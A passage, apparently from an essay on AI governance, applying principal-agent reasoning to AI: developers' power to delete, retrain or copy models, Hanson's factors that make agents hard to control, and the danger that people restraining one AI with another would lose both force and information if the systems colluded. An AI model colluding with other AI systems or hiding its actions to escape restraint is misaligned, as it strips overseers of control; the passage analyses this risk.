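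Some of the institutions' advantages do carry over to AI. A developer has more power over a model than a hospital has over a surgeon, because it can delete or retrain the model. It can also easily copy a good one. Carlier and Davidson suggest that easy copying could increase competition between AI agents and so limit the rents they can extract. Governments can fine the developer, although fining the model itself would be of no use. These powers last only while people control the computers and can tell when to intervene.

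Hanson lists several factors that make agents hard to control, including that they can coordinate easily, that they are hard to replace, and that their actions are hidden from other agents as well as from the principal. These three factors all weaken rivalry. Hanson holds other things equal when he draws his conclusion about intelligence, but greater intelligence might change these factors, most obviously if Yudkowsky is right that very capable systems could make binding deals with each other.

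Carlier and Davidson imagine powerful AI systems holding others to their agreements. This kind of enforcement would also depend more on rivalry than human institutions do. A court can have a surgeon arrested without needing her rival to make the arrest. If people could restrain one AI system only with the help of another, they would depend on the second system for force as well as information, and they would lose both if the two systems colluded.
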